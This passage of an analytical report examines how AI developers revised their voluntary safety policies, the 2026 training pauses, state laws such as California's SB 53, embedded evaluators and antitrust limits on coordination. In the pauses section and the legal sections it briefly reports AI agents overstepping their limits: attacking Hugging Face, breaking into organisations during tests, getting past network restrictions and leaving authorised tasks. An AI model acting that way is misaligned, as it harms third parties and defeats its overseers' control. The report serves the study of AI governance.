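Developers keep their unreleased models secret, so Anthropic will often have to decide whether these conditions apply without knowing much about its rivals, as it admits in the policy. In uncertain cases the default used to be delay, because the old escape clause required evidence about rivals before Anthropic could go ahead without its usual safeguards, but the default is now to continue, because the new policy requires such evidence before Anthropic has to stop.

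Anthropic added new duties in return. Every three to six months, it must publish a Risk Report that covers its released models and some that only its employees use, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. It must also maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it does not treat as hard commitments. Its board must approve any change to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in the company's decisions.

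### The case for dropping a lone promise

Anthropic's main argument is that if it paused alone, less careful companies would lead, and Anthropic would lose its influence and its ability to do safety research. This is the problem of growing temptation discussed earlier, except that Anthropic thinks breaking its commitment would also be better for everyone else.

Whether that is true depends on how rivals would respond. Suppose, with invented figures, that Anthropic's next model has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and a rival's has a 10% chance, and that the two risks are independent. If Anthropic pauses for good, the total risk is 10%. If it continues, the total risk is 1 − 0.95 × 0.90, or 14.5%. Continuing can therefore raise the total risk even if Anthropic is more careful than its rival, because Anthropic's model adds to the risk from the rival's.

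Continuing would be safer if it changed what the rival did. If Anthropic's research and example cut the rival's risk from 10% to 4%, the total risk would fall to 8.8%. To break even, Anthropic would have to cut the rival's risk almost in half, to about 5.3%. A short pause complicates the calculation because both models would arrive eventually, but the argument still depends on Anthropic's influence over other developers.

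There is some evidence of such influence. GovAI count 11 other companies that adopted similar policies after Anthropic published the first one, and these policies helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. But that first policy included the promise to pause, and the weaker revision could be just as influential. GovAI worry that other companies will now use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, perhaps without adding anything like the Risk Reports.

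The other argument for the change is that it encourages honesty. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold forces a company to pause, the company has a reason not to declare it. Suppose a pause would cost $2 billion, and wrongly treating a dangerous model as safe would cost the company $3 billion on average. A company weighing only these costs would declare the threshold crossed only if it thought the chance that the model was dangerous was above two thirds. If a declaration led only to a public report and extra safeguards costing $0.3 billion, the company would declare at any chance above 10%. The milder rule leads to earlier warnings but requires less action in response.

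After testing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic decided on 10 February 2026 that the model had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. The company added that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would have liked. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its safety policy removed that threshold and kept only a much higher one for AI research. The timing is consistent with both a supporter's argument that the old rule was about to put pressure on the company's judgement and a critic's argument that Anthropic dropped the rule just as it was about to become burdensome.

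Another way to counter the incentive to underreport is to let someone other than the developer decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic writes that third parties should probably do this for the whole industry. Its own policy requires an outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions, or when the Trust asks for one. A third party also checks each year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

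Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, argues that people made important decisions because of Anthropic's old promise, and that breaking it makes future agreements harder, both among developers and between developers and governments. He credits Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to act on the promise. In a second post, he calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time.

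GovAI was at first critical of version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy but came to mildly favour it. GovAI agrees that Anthropic gave people the impression that its promise was binding and failed to correct that impression. But GovAI had never expected the company to pause, and it thinks an honest policy is better than a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep. It also thinks invoking the escape clause would have been worse, because Anthropic would have had a reason to argue that its models added very little risk.

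A promise that may not be kept can still do some good. GovAI acknowledges that the promise to pause made it more embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards, and that a pause would have been a credible warning. A Risk Report that admitted to a serious danger while defending the release would attract less attention than a pause. When the company with the strongest promise gives it up, developers deciding whether to trust one another lose some assurance, even if they thought there was only a one-in-five chance it would pause.

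Anthropic has a fairly good record so far on its non-binding goals. By April 2026 it had met two of them, including the launch of ambitious security research projects. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met another on 6 October, almost three months early, by building an automated system to find ways around its safeguards against biological weapons. The goal was for the system to match or beat everything that outside participants in Anthropic's reward programme had found. Anthropic chose goals it thought it could achieve and judged the results itself, so this record is better evidence of its ability to plan than of what it would give up for safety.

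### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework works much like Anthropic's policy. Under the first version, from December 2023, the company rated each model's risk from low to critical after accounting for safeguards. It would release only models rated medium or below, and would stop developing any rated critical. The second version, from April 2025, uses two capability thresholds. Models that reach "High" need adequate safeguards before release, and those that reach "Critical" also need them during development.

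In that version OpenAI also added a clause that lets it reduce its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the danger has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. This gives OpenAI less room to relax its commitments than Anthropic has, because OpenAI's normal rule applies until the company announces an exception, whereas Anthropic's promises to delay apply only once it finds that their conditions hold.

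But OpenAI still decides for itself when its exception applies. Its Safety Advisory Group reviews models and makes recommendations, which company leaders can overrule. In 2025, OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk, and it now handles persuasion through its rules on how people may use its models. In August 2026, after its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI said it would rewrite its safety rules, but that announcement doesn't show whether the new rules will be stricter.

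In its first framework, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind said that if a model approached a dangerous capability before the safeguards were ready, the company would put development or deployment on hold or take other measures, such as more precise tests, but it never promised an unconditional pause. In February 2025, a year before Anthropic made its own promises depend on what rivals did, Google DeepMind added that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Later revisions added sections on manipulation, on models that pursue the wrong goals, and on models used only inside the company.

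Under its February 2025 framework, Meta would stop developing a model that posed a critical risk the company couldn't reduce. Meta counted a risk as critical only if the model would uniquely enable one of the disasters listed in the framework. If a rival had already released a model that could enable the same disaster, Meta's model would not meet that test. Rivals' conduct could therefore affect Meta's obligations even without a separate escape clause.

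The table sorts the main revisions by their effect on what the developer has to do.

| Developer and date | Clause | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | New threshold for models that speed up AI research | Stricter |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of three | Looser |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Escape clause no longer needs an extreme emergency | Looser |
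| Anthropic, March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes | Stricter |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | No deadline for defining the next level's tests | Looser |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Safeguards need not stop sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Delay depends on competitors | Looser |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Regular Risk Reports | Stricter |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Trust can ask for an outside review | Stricter |
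| Anthropic, May 2026 | New wording for the threshold on novel chemical and biological weapons | Unclear |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | At least 200 employees see the full Risk Report, instead of all regular staff | Looser |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safeguards may fall if a rival's are weaker | Looser |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Persuasion no longer tracked | Looser |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Rewrite announced | Unclear |
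| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Measures may depend on other developers | Looser |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Manipulation and misaligned goals covered | Stricter |
| Meta, by June 2026 | More detail on how it identifies risks | Stricter |

Adding up the rows would be misleading, because losing a promise to pause matters more than gaining a reporting rule. The stricter revisions mostly require a developer to examine more dangers or publish more about them, while the most important looser ones reduce the chance that it will have to pause. This is roughly what we would expect from the discussion of founding costs, since a company that already has a testing team can test for one more danger with little extra work.

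### The AI Safety Index

The most prominent outside assessment of these revisions is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. They graded against absolute standards and weighted each indicator as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

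The panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their promises to pause, some by making them depend on competitors. Reviewers called this "moving goalposts". The institute recommends that Anthropic and Google DeepMind reverse the change, and that OpenAI end its leaders' power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group.

According to Axios, the panel includes several researchers and advocates who are very worried about advanced AI, so a different panel might have given higher grades. The finding about pauses depends less on who was on the panel, because anyone can compare the old and new documents. But it covers four quite different changes in one sentence. Anthropic gave up a promise that many people had understood as firm, whereas Google DeepMind had left itself an alternative to pausing from the start.

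The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each a C+ for their safety frameworks. In the July edition, OpenAI's grade was unchanged, Google DeepMind's fell to a C, and Anthropic's rose to a B-, even though that edition criticised Anthropic for weakening its framework's best-known promise. Reviewers may have thought that the Risk Reports and other additions made up for this. Small changes between editions may also mean very little, since each reviewer chooses the weights.

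Five of the nine companies answered the survey, including all four that had weakened their promises. Mistral, which came last and had no such promise to weaken, was the only company to respond in Axios. It objected that the index penalises companies that release their model weights, whose customers can add whatever safeguards they need. Mistral was disputing its own grade and did not address the finding about pauses.

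The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. Over the next four months, two of the four developers paused some of their work.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic halted several kinds of work between August and November 2026, mostly after their own models had done something they shouldn't. Much of the halted work was reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, with rewards for success. A model given access to a computer during this training can misuse it.

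| Date | What the developer stopped | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| Early August | OpenAI: internal work on its Astra model that didn't meet stricter controls | It could not rule out that Astra had critical hacking abilities |
| August | OpenAI: some training of its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run until 28 August | Its agents attacked Hugging Face in July |
| August | Anthropic: outside tests of hacking ability, and riskier training environments for several weeks | Its models had broken into three organisations during tests |
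| September | OpenAI: other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | An agent in training got past network restrictions |
| September | OpenAI: the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In tests, the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised tasks |
| November | Anthropic: general release of new advanced models | No incident, according to Amodei |

Anthropic had given up its unconditional promise in February, and OpenAI's policy had a clause that might have let it follow less careful rivals. Both still stopped valuable work, and there were more pauses in four months than anyone would have predicted from the revised policies alone. A weak promise is therefore poor evidence that a developer will never hold back.

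Some of this may have been compliance with a rule, though. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development for a model with Critical capability, and in early August the company paused work on a model that might have reached that level. It later confirmed that Astra had reached it. A safety policy is supposed to produce this sequence, in which a threshold triggers a requirement for safeguards and that requirement delays work. Here it happened under a policy that reviewers had criticised a month earlier.

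The other pauses in August and September fit a simpler explanation. A company whose agents have just broken into someone else's computers has to find out how it happened, whatever it has promised. If it does nothing, it may face lawsuits, investigations and frightened customers. Keohane would call much of this harmony, since stopping was already in the developer's own interest. These pauses are better evidence that companies respond to accidents than that they would give up a large advantage to prevent one.

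These pauses differ from the one Anthropic promised in 2023 mainly in their timing. Anthropic's old policy required it to stop before a dangerous model existed if it lacked the safeguards, and outsiders could have asked whether it had crossed the threshold. When a developer pauses after an incident, it decides what to stop and for how long. OpenAI started releasing Astra on 3 September, within a week of restarting its largest training run, and less than three weeks later another of its agents got past its controls. The August pause may have been too short, or OpenAI may have been watching its agents more closely and noticed something it would previously have missed.

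The August pauses bear on the argument that a developer that pauses alone gives the lead to less careful rivals. OpenAI lost some weeks of training and still released one of the most capable models in the world shortly afterwards, which suggests that a leading developer can stop for a few weeks without falling far behind. This is much weaker evidence about a pause of six months or a year, which Anthropic might have needed to protect its models from the most capable governments. Anthropic and OpenAI also paused some of their work at around the same time, so neither paused while the other continued at full speed.

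Anthropic's decision in November is harder to attribute to an accident. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security work could keep up. Like the delay in training its next model, discussed earlier, the pause resembles what the 2023 promise described. Anthropic's written policy may have played some part. The company had activated part of it earlier that month, before its planned stock-market listing, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The listing could have encouraged or discouraged the pause, because investors want new products but another break-in would alarm them.

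Since April, Anthropic's policy has stated that the company is free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. The company can end a pause at its own discretion too. In September, OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards, which also leaves the decision to the company. A rival that wanted to match either company's restraint would not know how long that restraint would last or what would end it. The pauses may have reduced the danger from particular models, but they gave other developers very little assurance about the next model.

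## Law, outside inspection and conditional promises as supports for AI commitments

A developer can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes, so its rivals have little reason to rely on one. They would have more reason if a court could penalise a broken promise, or if outsiders could check whether the developer was keeping it. A developer can also lower its own risk by promising to act only if its rivals do. By the end of 2026, lawmakers and companies had tried all three approaches, though mostly in weak forms.

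### A duty to follow one's own policy

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), places the main duties on companies that earned more than $500 million in the previous year and have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish and follow a safety policy that describes its approach to ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, and the risks of models that only its employees use.

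SB 53 is much better at making a company follow its own safety rules than at protecting the content of those rules. The company sets its own thresholds and can change them at any time. It must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change, but it needs nobody's approval. Suppose a developer has promised not to release a model until outsiders have tested it. Releasing the model without the tests would break the law, but the developer would probably comply if it first removed the promise and published its reasons.

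Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Neither fine would be much of a deterrent by itself. In an invented example, keeping a promise would delay a model at a cost of $100 million, and the company sees a 50% chance of being fined if it breaks the promise. The expected fine is $0.5 million under the final law and would have been $5 million under the earlier version. A court's finding that the company broke its word could hurt it more than the fine, because customers and recruits would find the ruling harder to dismiss than a critic's complaint.

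Someone also has to discover the violation. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the gravest risks if they report a violation to the authorities. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Most other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

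### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Three other sets of rules resemble California's. The European code of practice supplements a binding law, the AI Act. A company that signs the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act, while one that refuses must show this some other way.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
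| **Policy required from** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 | August 2025 |
| **After a material change** | Publish reasons within 30 days | Publish reasons within 30 days | Publish reasons within 30 days | Send the new version to the EU's AI Office within five working days |
| **Outside checks** | Company describes its own approach | Company describes its own approach | Independent audit every year | Outside evaluators, with exceptions |
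| **Reporting serious incidents** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

New York copied most of California's text. But under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a special office in the Department of Financial Services administers the law, and the large developers pay the office's costs. A developer must file a disclosure statement with this office before operating a frontier model in the state. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the original figures were $10 million and $30 million.

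Illinois went further by requiring audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that the governor signed the law on 6 July 2026. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The developer and auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must report any material deviation from the law's requirements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Unlike the White House Accord, the law makes some of the auditor's findings public.

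California had considered the same idea. A version of SB 53 described in a California State Assembly analysis would have required annual audits, starting in 2030 so that a new industry of AI auditors had time to grow. The final law does not require them. Supporters of these laws gave up audits in one state and most of the penalties in two, which fits Keohane's view that rules are hard to create.

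Existing commitments also made the laws easier to write, because legislators could copy from the companies' voluntary safety policies. Those policies also made it harder for companies to argue that a legal requirement to have them was impractical. In SB 53, the legislature found that the major developers had already made safety policies an industry best practice, and it required them to continue. OpenAI has endorsed the resulting set of nearly identical state laws as the basis for a national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

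The European code requires more of companies than the American laws do. A signatory chooses how much risk it will accept from its most capable models, but it must decide this in advance and must not proceed with a model that exceeds that level. Under the AI Act, the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $20 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $600 million. But in 2025 Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

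### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

SB 53 faced its first public test within six weeks of taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model launched as High risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. In its report on the model, OpenAI acknowledged it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had then broken the law by failing to follow its own policy. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, explains that the policy requires extra safeguards for models with High cybersecurity risk, meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group said OpenAI hadn't put these safeguards in place before the release.

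OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if a High-risk model also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. It called its wording ambiguous. It said that its tests and experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it. The Midas Project answered that an older, weaker OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release.

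The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no official decision on the allegation is publicly known. In contract disputes, courts often interpret an ambiguous clause against the party that wrote it. SB 53 has no such rule, so a developer may benefit from its own unclear drafting.

The dispute arose only because OpenAI had cautiously rated the model High. If it had rated the model just below High, nobody could have accused it of omitting the safeguards that a High rating requires. A legal duty that depends on a company's own rating gives the company a reason to choose a lower one, much as Anthropic's old promise to pause did.

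The question came up again in July, after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reported that the models had apparently worked independently for days, so OpenAI could no longer easily argue that they lacked autonomy. Several experts also thought the models had reached Critical, the level at which OpenAI's policy requires it to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. But the definition of Critical refers to finding software flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws in this attack were serious enough to qualify.

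### Whether the duty rewards weaker policies

xAI's experience shows why developers might be tempted to write vague policies, which leave them fewer promises to violate. In August 2025 xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a particular test. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, writes that xAI released a model a week later that scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. Critics would have found the problem much harder to demonstrate if the policy hadn't included a precise number.

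Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, thinks Anthropic has already responded to SB 53 in this way. Just before the law took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher says this document is much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy and lists levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. Anthropic kept its more detailed promises in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which is voluntary.

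This supports the objection, but it doesn't explain why, two months later, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. If the promise wasn't in the document that the law made binding, keeping it created little legal risk. Competition, the reason Anthropic gave, is a better explanation. Having two documents could even help preserve ambitious promises, because a company can make them in the voluntary one without risking a fine whenever it falls short. SB 53 still applies to the voluntary document in part, because it prohibits misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

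Audits don't fix weak policies. Gallagher points out that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had complied with its Compliance Framework, because the framework is easy to comply with. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, has argued that AI changes too quickly for lawmakers to define the best standards. Gallagher thinks he is probably right, but she doesn't want the companies to write the standards either. She prefers the arrangement in American accounting, where an independent board writes them under the supervision of a federal regulator. A legislature could address part of the problem without choosing any standards, by letting developers tighten their policies immediately but requiring 60 days' notice before they loosen a rule. This would prevent a company from removing a promise the week before it became hard to keep.

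### What the law missed in 2026

The attack on Hugging Face exposed a gap in the incident-reporting rule in California's SB 53. Developers must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident", which in most cases means one that has caused death, injury or catastrophic damage. The term also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, if this greatly increases the risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to produce it is exempt. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the attack. Part of that conclusion could be disputed, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking rather than deception. The state would have kept any report confidential.

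OpenAI then asked California to make the law stricter. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as a model breaking through another company's security. OpenAI was already paying for better controls, so a law would have made its rivals pay too. An industry executive told Fortune (2026) that competitors might struggle to absorb such costs. OpenAI would gain from this, but a rule that applies to everyone also makes restraint less risky for each company.

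In September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack. His office later subpoenaed OpenAI as part of a wider inquiry into the company's security incidents (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing information and had strengthened its safeguards (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

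California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company created a public nuisance and engaged in unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Such claims don't require proof that a company broke its own safety policy. If the state wins, developers may have more to fear from ordinary law after an accident than from SB 53 before one, and rewriting a policy would give them little protection.

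The state laws themselves may not last. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the California and New York laws could be prime targets for the federal agencies that President Trump has told to challenge state AI rules. Gallagher notes that in March 2026 the White House also recommended that Congress override state AI laws, without proposing any federal requirement to have a safety policy. SB 53 already does not apply where it conflicts with federal law or with a developer's contracts with federal agencies.

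### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei proposed three steps for slowing AI development. Developers would admit embedded evaluators, then coordinate on the pace of progress, and governments would cooperate internationally. He committed Anthropic to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would do the same.

An outside tester often has access to a model for a short time and sees only how it responds. Someone with an employee's access could also learn how the company interpreted its test results, whether staff had objected, and which models employees were already using. Many promises in a safety policy concern these matters.

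Faster detection makes cheating less attractive. In the first repeated game in this report, two developers could sustain a promise if the chance of meeting again was at least 0.5 per round, provided that each noticed a breach immediately. If a breach stays hidden for *n* rounds, that chance raised to the power *n* must be at least 0.5. With monthly rounds and a breach that stays hidden for a year, the required chance rises to about 0.94. An evaluator who uncovered the breach in the first month would bring it back to 0.5, but only if they could tell the rival and not just the company's managers.

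In October, OpenAI was finalising contracts with outside assessors, and Anthropic was bringing in independent evaluators and discussing collaborations with industry groups, their spokespeople told the Associated Press (*In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*, Los Angeles Times). Both companies were arranging their own inspections, and their answers leave open who could dismiss an evaluator, what an evaluator could publish, and what would happen after a bad finding.

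Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, told the Associated Press that evaluators whom the companies employ or hire may face undue pressure. The best evidence for this concern comes from an experiment in Gujarat, India. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied factories that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and many auditors falsely reported emissions just below the legal limit.

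For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they inspected reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much each one mattered. Judging whether an AI model is safe is also much harder than measuring smoke, so an AI evaluator would probably have more room to please a client.

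Illinois prohibits audit fees that depend on the result, but it still lets a developer choose its auditor, who may be lenient in order to be hired again. New York already collects money from developers to pay for its supervisory office. A similar fund could pay evaluators, and the state or an independent body could assign them to developers.

There may also be too few qualified inspectors. Anthropic has argued that broader outside review isn't yet feasible because no well-established organisations exist to do it. GovAI replied that Anthropic could help create them by promising to work with them, since this would show demand. Close access also carries risks, because every additional person who can see a company's systems might leak or steal something. Illinois lets developers restrict auditors' note-taking and require them to work on company premises. These precautions are reasonable, but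 a company could also use them to make an inspection less thorough.

Nuclear inspectors had the backing of a regulator that could close a plant and an insurer that charged more for bad ratings. An embedded evaluator may have neither. Ignoring a warning would then only damage a developer's reputation somewhat, and only if the public learned about the warning.

### "We will if they will"

Under a conditional promise, a developer agrees to do something if its rivals do it too. A company that fears falling behind can make this promise more easily because it doesn't have to act alone. Anthropic's current policy contains such promises, which GovAI thinks could encourage companies to copy one another's best safeguards. But the promises have no effect if every developer promises only to match the others and none goes first.

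In the earlier worked example, a developer that tried to found a rule lost 6, and another 10 if the others didn't join, so it needed a benefit of at least 1.67 per period to make the attempt worthwhile. If a conditional promise lets it wait for proof that the others have joined, the loss of 10 disappears and the required benefit falls to 1. If getting this proof means losing another 4, the required benefit rises to 1.67 again. Keeping the rule still requires a benefit of 0.56, because the temptation to break it hasn't changed. Conditional promises therefore mainly help to create cooperation, and other supports have to maintain it.

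A conditional promise is more likely to take effect if it doesn't require every rival to join. Suppose a developer will hold back a model only if all five of its rivals do, and each has an independent 80% chance of agreeing. The chance that all five agree is 33%. If the developer requires at least four of the five, the chance rises to 74%, but one rival could then keep advancing while the others hold back. The sensible choice depends on whether that rival is a minor competitor or a leader.

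Each side also needs to know whether the other has met the condition. If a rival hasn't released a new model for four months, it may be holding back for safety, or it may have had a failed training run. A developer can also end a working agreement by wrongly concluding that the other has cheated. If there is a 5% chance each month that one developer makes this mistake and stops complying for good, the agreement has only a 54% chance of surviving a year, even if both are honest. They could reduce this danger by agreeing in advance on what counts as a breach and by letting an evaluator investigate before either responds.

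The order of Amodei's three steps therefore makes sense. A company can admit evaluators on its own without giving up much, and rivals could later use the evaluators' findings to check whether a coordinated slowdown was working. The evaluators would need permission to share those findings, and the developers would have to agree on what to measure. They might choose the computing power used for training, the date when employees first used a model, or whether specified safeguards were in place.

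A law can provide the same assurance more directly, since each developer knows that its rivals have the same duty. GovAI argues that if Anthropic believes it can't act safely alone, then by its own logic it should push harder for regulation.

### A model of promises with penalties

In *Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape from Over-Regulation in AI Development* (2022), The Anh Han, Tom Lenaerts, Francisco Santos and Luís Moniz Pereira modelled a race to build a powerful AI system. Developers compete for a large prize. Each can work safely, or work unsafely and finish faster but risk a disaster that wipes out its gains. The model is evolutionary, meaning developers tend to copy whichever strategies have been earning more.

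Suppose, for example, that working unsafely is 1.5 times as fast, that the prize is large enough to outweigh everything else, and that two equally fast developers share it on average. If both work unsafely, each earns 1.5 × (1 − *p*) times as much per month as if both were safe, where *p* is the chance of disaster. Both therefore earn more by working safely when *p* is above one third. But an unsafe developer takes the whole prize when competing with a safe one. If half of the developers are safe, unsafe work still earns more on average until *p* reaches about 0.78. When *p* is between one third and 0.78, developers move towards unsafe work, although all of them would earn more if everyone worked safely.

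Penalising all unsafe work would solve this, but below one third it would also prevent faster work that, in the model, leaves the developers better off. Han and his colleagues therefore let developers choose whether to make a binding promise to work safely. Rivals or an institution then penalise only those that break the promise. The researchers found that this arrangement led to socially beneficial outcomes across the risk levels they considered.

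This resembles SB 53, which also penalises developers for breaking their own promises. The main difference is that everyone in the model makes the same promise, to work safely, while SB 53 lets each developer decide what its promise requires. The result supports a joint pledge with fixed content and real penalties more than it supports a law that enforces whatever a company has written.

The model's assumptions also favour voluntary promises. In the model, a disaster harms the developer that caused it, but most supporters of AI regulation worry about harm to everyone else. If a disaster also hurt the public, a risk of one third would be far too high to accept. The penalties work because someone can detect and punish violations. The model also assumes that successful strategies spread gradually through a large population, which may be a poor description of how a few leading AI companies behave.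 The model shows that promises with penalties can work under favourable conditions, but not that developers have those conditions.

### Antitrust law

Competition law normally prohibits the kind of agreement that a coordinated slowdown would need. A company can delay its own product for almost any reason, but rivals that agree to delay theirs are limiting competition. In the United States, anyone who loses money because of an illegal agreement can sue for three times the loss.

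A safety motive isn't necessarily a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled on an engineering society that banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected this argument because antitrust law is based on the premise that competition is good, and an industry can't decide otherwise for itself. AI developers could try to show that their case is different because a particular agreement made a dangerous product safer, but they couldn't be confident of winning.

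Courts have good reason to be suspicious of agreements between competitors. In 1969 the United States government accused the major carmakers of conspiring for years to delay pollution-control equipment. They settled without admitting it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in total for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required. AI companies could misuse a safety agreement in the same way, by promising one another not to exceed a low standard.

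Some cooperation carries much less legal risk. Developers can usually share information about dangerous flaws, or help write testing standards that each remains free to exceed. They can also jointly ask the government for a stricter law. Agreements about release dates or the size of training runs carry much more risk. A public promise to slow down if a named rival does too falls in between, because a regulator might treat it as an invitation to make an illegal agreement.

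Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that developers could coordinate, and in October 2026 the press reported an antitrust lawsuit on the subject. A complaint doesn't establish that coordination is illegal, but the prospect of fighting one in court may keep cautious lawyers from approving it. Officials could promise not to prosecute a particular plan, but private parties could still sue. An exemption passed by Congress would give stronger protection.

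Since 1975, US law has given American oil companies a limited antitrust defence when they help the International Energy Agency share oil in an emergency. The companies must follow plans that the government has approved, and officials monitor their meetings. A similar defence for AI developers could let them agree on a temporary slowdown while an official checked that they weren't also discussing prices or customers. It would have to specify what they could agree on and when the defence expired, because a general waiver would also protect agreements to weaken safety.
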